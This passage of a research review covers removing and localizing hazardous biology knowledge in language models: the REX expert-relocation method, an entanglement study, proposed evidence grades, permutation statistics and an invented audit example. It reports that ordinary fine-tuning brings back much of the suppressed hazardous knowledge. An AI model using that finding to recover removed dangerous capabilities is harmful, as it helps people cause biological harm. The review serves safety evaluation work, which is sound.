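SGTM requires training a model from scratch. In October 2026, Jin and colleagues applied a similar idea to models that had already been trained, with a method called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Two of the three models they used, Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, have 256 experts per layer and use eight for each token.

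Jin and colleagues added eight experts to every layer, copied from the original experts that the model used more for hazardous text than for general text, and then weakened the originals. During further training, hazardous text could change only the new experts, and general text only the old ones. Additional penalties trained the router to send hazardous text, but not general text, to the new experts. They then deleted the new experts and used RMU to remove any hazardous knowledge that remained.

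The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions. The fine-tuning is the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions as before.

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts removed, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU cleanup alone, no new experts | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| New experts removed, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
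| Removal and cleanup, then fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Cleanup, fine-tuning with the new experts attached, then removal | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

Much of the knowledge remained outside the intended region. After Jin and colleagues removed the new experts, the models kept 65% to 84% of their original above-chance accuracy. They attribute this to incomplete forgetting in the old experts and to parts of the model that relocation never changed, such as attention. Most of the drop to about 30% came from the cleanup. In Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, ordinary fine-tuning then brought accuracy back almost exactly to its level before the cleanup.

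Removing the new experts had a lasting effect. When Jin and colleagues fine-tuned models that had received only the cleanup, accuracy rose to between 71.5% and 81.0%, about 16 points higher than in the models that had also lost the new experts. So the method moved some of the knowledge into the new experts, or at least something the models needed to use it.

The last row of the table shows Jin and colleagues' recommended procedure, which keeps the new experts attached during fine-tuning so that they absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns. This protects a developer who wants to fine-tune a model before publishing it. But people who download the public version won't have those experts when they fine-tune it. The second-to-last row gives a better idea of what they might recover.

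Jin and colleagues ran a random control on Intern-S2. Removing eight randomly chosen old experts from each layer lowered accuracy from 79.4% to 78.9%, while removing the eight new ones lowered it to 64.3%. MMLU scores were almost the same either way. However, the router had learned to send most hazardous text to the new experts and may seldom have sent it to the random ones. Removing the old experts that the model used most for biology would have been a harder test.

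Jin and colleagues conclude that the new experts store the knowledge. Their strongest evidence is that putting the experts back into Qwen3.5 raised accuracy from 32.4% to 80.8%, with the rest of the model left as it was after the cleanup. But fine-tuning the model without the experts raised its accuracy to 63.0%, so it already held much of the knowledge in a suppressed form. The new experts may have supplied some facts and also given the model a way around the suppression. Adding them to a model trained on filtered data would show how much knowledge they hold themselves, though only if that model used compatible activations.

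The removal also affected harmless biology. Ten biology and health subjects make up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57% to 75% of the drop in its score. In Intern-S2, accuracy on these subjects was 68.2% after removal and cleanup, compared with 85.8% after cleanup alone. On all other subjects, the two versions differed by one point. Jin and colleagues see this as a sign that their method removes knowledge, whereas RMU only suppresses answers. They may be right, but the public version would also be less useful to doctors and students.

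### Entanglement

Whether a developer can remove a model's knowledge of dangerous virology without losing the rest of its biology may depend on how entangled the two are, meaning how much their representations overlap inside the model. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt tested this in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026) by changing the model while keeping the data and unlearning methods the same.

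They trained six models on Wikipedia with Shilov and colleagues' setup, but used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of training. They did not delete the reserved weights. To check that the training had worked, they used three measures of separation to compare the models' final activations on biology articles with those on other articles. The more of its training a model had done with SGTM, the further apart the two sets of activations were, with the largest change between 40% and 60%.

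Wybitul and colleagues then made every model unlearn biology using three methods, none of which received information about the reserved weights. They compared how much general knowledge the models lost when their error on biology had risen by the same amount. With RMU and WGA, which lowers the probability of the original text, the most disentangled models lost about a quarter as much as the most entangled one. The third method, WDR, trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from their starting values. With WDR, the most disentangled models' loss of general knowledge was only about 1.3 times lower, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

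The pattern had exceptions. With RMU, the model that had received SGTM for 20% of its training did about as well as the most disentangled ones. For subjects close to biology, such as medicine, the more disentangled models again lost less with WGA and WDR, but the results for RMU were unclear. These subjects matter most for hazardous knowledge, because a developer will usually want to keep the science closest to the knowledge being removed.

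Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may have changed more than entanglement. It probably also changed where biology knowledge was stored, because it was designed to concentrate that knowledge in the reserved weights. The more disentangled models were therefore probably also more localized, and the experiment cannot separate the effects of disentanglement and localization. Lee and colleagues found that unlearning worked no better in the region that held the facts, which gives some reason to think entanglement matters more, but their experiment used different models and facts about invented authors.

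For ordinary models, Das and Roy measured the overlap between the directions that distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones and the main directions the model uses for general text. The overlap was between 0.19 and 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as partial separation. But in a space with 4,096 dimensions, like Qwen3-8B's, randomly chosen directions would overlap with the general ones by less than 0.02. Any two kinds of text probably share more than random directions do, but the hazardous directions were far from separate, and Das and Roy found that stronger unlearning still reduced some of the models' general abilities.

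## What a well-supported claim would have to report

KUDA, LOCUS and REX each provide some evidence about where hazardous knowledge is, but of different kinds. One relies on a causal trace of ordinary facts, another on swapped activations, and the third on removable parts that restore the answers when reinserted. Without a common scale, readers can mistake all three for the same claim.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) suggests how to build a well-supported claim by listing what a researcher may and may not conclude from each kind of evidence. If a probe can predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable there, but not that the layer computes it. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can say that the change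 had this effect under the conditions tested. That result doesn't show that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect would survive new attempts to get around the model's safeguards.

### Five grades of evidence

The grades below apply the same idea to stored knowledge. They are a new combination of tests that neuroscientists and AI researchers use, not a published standard.

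| Grade | Evidence | What a developer can say | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Readable | A probe reads the knowledge from the region, on new facts and wordings, and beats its control task | "Information about smallpox is available here" | Choose regions for further tests |
| 2. Influential | Changing the region changes the answers | "Changing this region changes the answers we tested" | Correct or suppress particular answers, then test the result |
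| 3. Necessary and specific | Disabling the region removes the knowledge and spares related subjects, and disabling matched random regions does much less | "The model normally relies on this region for smallpox" | Switch the region off in a model that nobody else can retrain |
| 4. Sufficient | Transplanting the region gives the knowledge to a model that never had it | "This region can supply the knowledge", or a stated share of it | Guard the region's weights as hazardous material |
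| 5. Exclusive | With the region disabled, further training does not bring the knowledge back | "We found no usable copy elsewhere" | Consider publishing the model without the region |

Passing a higher grade does not guarantee passing the lower ones. For example, if a model keeps two complete copies of some knowledge, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits equally well instead of picking one. A developer should likewise report the result for each grade, including failures, not only the highest grade passed.

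How much evidence a developer needs depends on the purpose. Wang and Veitch point out that a successful edit trivially shows that a behavior can be edited at that location. Monitoring a model's truthfulness through a few attention heads requires more, namely showing that those heads are unique, or at least necessary. They allow that there may be useful standards in between, but they see no useful sense in which a behavior is located somewhere that does no better than a randomly chosen location. By that standard, knowledge has not been located in a region that reaches only grade 2.

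Nobody can fully establish grade 5, because a more determined attempt might still recover the knowledge. The claim should therefore state how much retraining the developer tried, and on what data.

### What to specify

"The model's knowledge of smallpox is in layer 12" leaves out most of what another researcher would need to test the claim. A developer should specify five things:

- The knowledge: which facts or skills the claim covers, which questions measure them, and which comparison questions rule out a superficial cue.
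- The meaning of "located": readable, causal or editable. If the claim is causal, the developer should say whether the experiment tests necessity, sufficiency or both.
- The units: layers, neurons, single weights or learned features.
- The size budget: how large the region may be, and how the developer counts its size. A budget of two layers is not comparable with a budget of 50 features, and results at several sizes are more informative than results at one.
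- The procedure: how the developer searched for the region, intervened on it and scored the outcome.

Each of these choices can change the result. Elhelo and colleagues showed this for the question format, Zhang and Nanda for the intervention method, and Korznikov and colleagues for the choice of features.

The developer should also report what the same search finds when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper shows a similar problem with BERT, where a probe on the model's activations could judge the sentiment of film reviews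 better than chance even when the model's weights were random. If a model that never learned the subject isn't available, the developer can use the paper's less compute-intensive substitutes, such as randomizing part of the network or shuffling the labels, some of which need only a single run of the model.

Repeating the search shows whether it finds the same region each time. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers looked for the components that four models use to distinguish living from nonliving things. They searched three times with different sets of examples. Of all the connections found by either of two searches, 80% to 100% were found by both. Random sets of connections did not restore the models' performance. If each search had found a different region, the results would be hard to reconcile with a single location, even if each region performed well.

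These details matter most to people outside the field, who can't judge a method by experience. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that gave contradictory explanations of the same behavior in a neural network. A third study found that both were partly right, but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want shared guidelines for checking such work, and cite the minimum reporting rules that biologists adopted for experiments on gene activity. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. A developer could report all five items above and still have chosen random regions that were certain to do worse in the comparison.

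### Formal tests from research on circuits

Researchers who study circuits have gone further than most in turning such criteria into statistical tests. A circuit is a set of components, and the connections between them, that supposedly performs one task. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) tested six published circuits. Two came from small transformers built to contain a known circuit, and four came from trained models. One of those four continues repeated sequences, and another completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

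Three of their tests are strict:

- Equivalence: on random examples, the circuit alone outperforms the full model about as often as the full model outperforms the circuit.
- Independence: after researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's scores bear no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
- Minimality: no connection in the circuit is as dispensable as connections added at random.

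The two constructed circuits passed all three tests, as expected. None of the other four passed the equivalence test. The circuit for repeated sequences passed the other two tests, and the circuit for completing computer documentation passed only minimality. The remaining two passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the connections in the circuit for years without making it match the full model less closely.

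They also compared the circuits with 100 random ones. Removing any of the four did significantly more damage than removing random connections from the rest of the model. But when they disabled connections by substituting activations from a slightly altered prompt, removing either of two circuits did more damage than disabling the whole model. This didn't happen when they substituted zeros. A developer who disables a region in only one way could therefore be measuring a side effect of the method.

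The independence test could be adapted to look for leftover knowledge. A model with a region disabled may score no better than chance and still give slightly higher probabilities to the right answers on facts it used to know, which would show that some of the knowledge remains. Passing the test is weaker evidence, because it means only that the researchers did not detect a relationship, and almost any region would pass if the test used few enough questions. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often their tests miss a real effect.

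### A hypothetical audit

Suppose a developer invents an island and writes texts about its trees and birds, such as which tree has blue bark and which bird nests in it. The developer makes two copies of an existing language model and trains one on these texts and some ordinary text. The other copy gets the same training without the material about the trees. Since both copies started from the same weights, a region from one should still fit the other.

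A search picks out 2% of the first model's weights as the region that holds its knowledge of trees. The developer then tests the region with 1,000 multiple-choice questions, worded differently from those used in the search. Each has four options, so guessing gives 25%. All the numbers are invented:

| Condition | Questions about | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Trees | 80% |
| Region disabled | Trees | 27% |
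| One of 20 matched random regions disabled | Trees | 70% to 78% |
| Original model | Birds | 79% |
| Region disabled | Birds | 77% |
| Twin with the region transplanted | Trees | 61% |
| Region held at zero, then unrelated training | Trees | 58% |
| Twin after the same unrelated training | Trees | 26% |

The region passes the necessity test. Disabling it removed 53 of the 55 points that the original model scored above guessing, while disabling the most damaging random region removed 10. The resulting score of 27% is within the range of about 22% to 28% that guessing would usually produce on 1,000 questions.

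It also passes the specificity test, because accuracy on birds fell by only two points, no more than the smallest drop that any random region caused on the questions about trees. For hazardous knowledge, the developer would need to test several neighboring subjects, starting with the harmless science closest to the target.

The transplant partly succeeded. The twin had never read about the trees, so the region must have supplied facts and cannot be only a retrieval step. It supplied 36 of the 55 points, or about 65%. The rest of the knowledge may be elsewhere, or the region may work less well among the twin's other weights. The developer should also transplant random regions from the first model. If those raised the twin's score too, the facts would be spread much more widely than the claim suggests.

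The region fails the exclusivity test. The developer kept its weights at zero, so that training could not rebuild it, and trained the model on questions about history and geography. Accuracy on the trees rose to 58%, although nothing in this training mentioned the island. Practice with multiple-choice questions can't explain the increase, because the same training left the twin at 26%. If the original model would still score 80% after this training, the share of knowledge recovered is

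$$R = \frac{58 - 26}{80 - 26} \approx 0.59$$

If a model either knows a fact or guesses, the transplant shows that the region can supply about 65% of what the model knew, and the recovery test shows that the rest of the model can supply about 60%. These add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of the known facts must be available from both places. The rest of the model therefore held duplicates of facts in the region, not just facts the search had missed, and these duplicates were unusable until further training.

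The developer can say that the model normally relies on this 2% of its weights to answer questions about the trees, and that the region can supply about two-thirds of that knowledge, but not that deleting the region removes the knowledge. If the subject were a pathogen instead of trees, the developer could reasonably switch the region off in a hosted model as one safeguard among others, but could not reasonably publish the model with the region deleted. A developer who stopped after the random controls would have seen accuracy fall almost to chance and might have published that model.

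The next step would be to search the recovered model for a second region, disable both and repeat the recovery test. If this took many rounds, the knowledge would not be in a small region, and each round would probably remove more of the model's knowledge about birds.

### Why 20 controls allow no p-value below 1/21

Disabling the claimed region did more damage than disabling any of the 20 random controls. If the claimed region were no different from the controls, each of the 21 regions would be equally likely to cause the largest loss. The p-value, which is the probability of this result under that assumption, is therefore 1/21, or about 0.048. It would be the same if accuracy had fallen to 69% instead of 27%.

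Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, give the general formula. If $b$ of $m$ random controls do at least as well as the result being tested,

$$p = \frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The paper addresses a mistake that researchers in genetics often made, which was to use $b/m$ instead. Here, that would give an impossible p-value of zero. With 20 controls and a p-value threshold of 0.01, this mistake would produce a false positive 4.8% of the time instead of 1%.

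The mistake becomes more serious when researchers run many tests. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes, each compared with 1,000 random rearrangements of the data. Even if no gene had any effect, about 30 would get a p-value of zero, and no correction for the number of tests would remove them. A developer who tries 50 candidate regions and reports the best has a similar problem. The usual correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.001, which a result can reach only with at least 999 controls.

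Twenty controls are enough to reject the hypothesis that the region is an ordinary random one, but too few to show that it is far better than most random regions. Shi and colleagues ask whether a circuit beats at least 90% of random circuits. A region that beat exactly 90% of random regions would win 20 comparisons in a row about 12% of the time, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. The developer would need 29 straight wins to bring that chance below 5%. Disabling another random region takes little computing, so there is seldom a good reason to stop at 20.

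Adding more randomly chosen control regions won't correct for using a search to choose the claimed region. Testing on new wordings helps. The developer could also run the same search for other invented subjects, then check how much disabling the regions it finds affects the questions about trees.

### Does location matter if removal works?

A developer might object that this effort is misdirected, because the aim is to remove hazardous knowledge reliably, wherever it was. Good evidence supports this view. Hase and Bansal found that locating knowledge hardly helped with editing it, and Lee and colleagues and Qian and colleagues found much the same for unlearning.

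Qian and colleagues also show how a developer could choose which weights to change during unlearning without locating the knowledge. They rank small groups of weights by how much a planned unlearning step is expected to help the model forget, minus the damage it is expected to do elsewhere. On a dataset based on TOFU, they combined this ranking with occasional changes to which weights were chosen during unlearning. The combination did better on average than other ways of choosing weights in 19 of 20 comparisons, although several of the differences were close to zero. The weights it selected for NPO and SimNPO, two similar unlearning methods, overlapped by only about a quarter.

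A developer who wants to publish a model can skip the first four grades, as the objection says, but the fifth still applies, because reliable removal means that no usable copy remains anywhere in the weights. A model's answers alone can't show this. Qian and colleagues' scores are higher when a model has forgotten the knowledge by the end of unlearning, but they don't show that it would stay forgotten after further training.

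Locating hazardous knowledge could also give a developer a reason to expect its removal to last. A recovery test covers only the attacks that someone has tried, whereas undoing the changes that stored a fact should also protect against attacks nobody has thought of. Boglioni and colleagues' oracle provides only thin support for this, because it resisted recovery better than SimNPO for only some kinds of detail.

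A developer who claims only to have removed the knowledge should be judged by recovery tests and doesn't need to show where in the weights it was stored. A developer who argues that the knowledge is gone because its region is gone has made location part of the safety case, and has to show that no other part of the model held it. Boglioni and colleagues accept that this may not be realistic for ordinary models, where memories may not be very localized. They suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training instead. The developer would then know where the knowledge was supposed to go, but would still have to test whether any of it had ended up elsewhere, as happened with much of it in Jin and colleagues' models.
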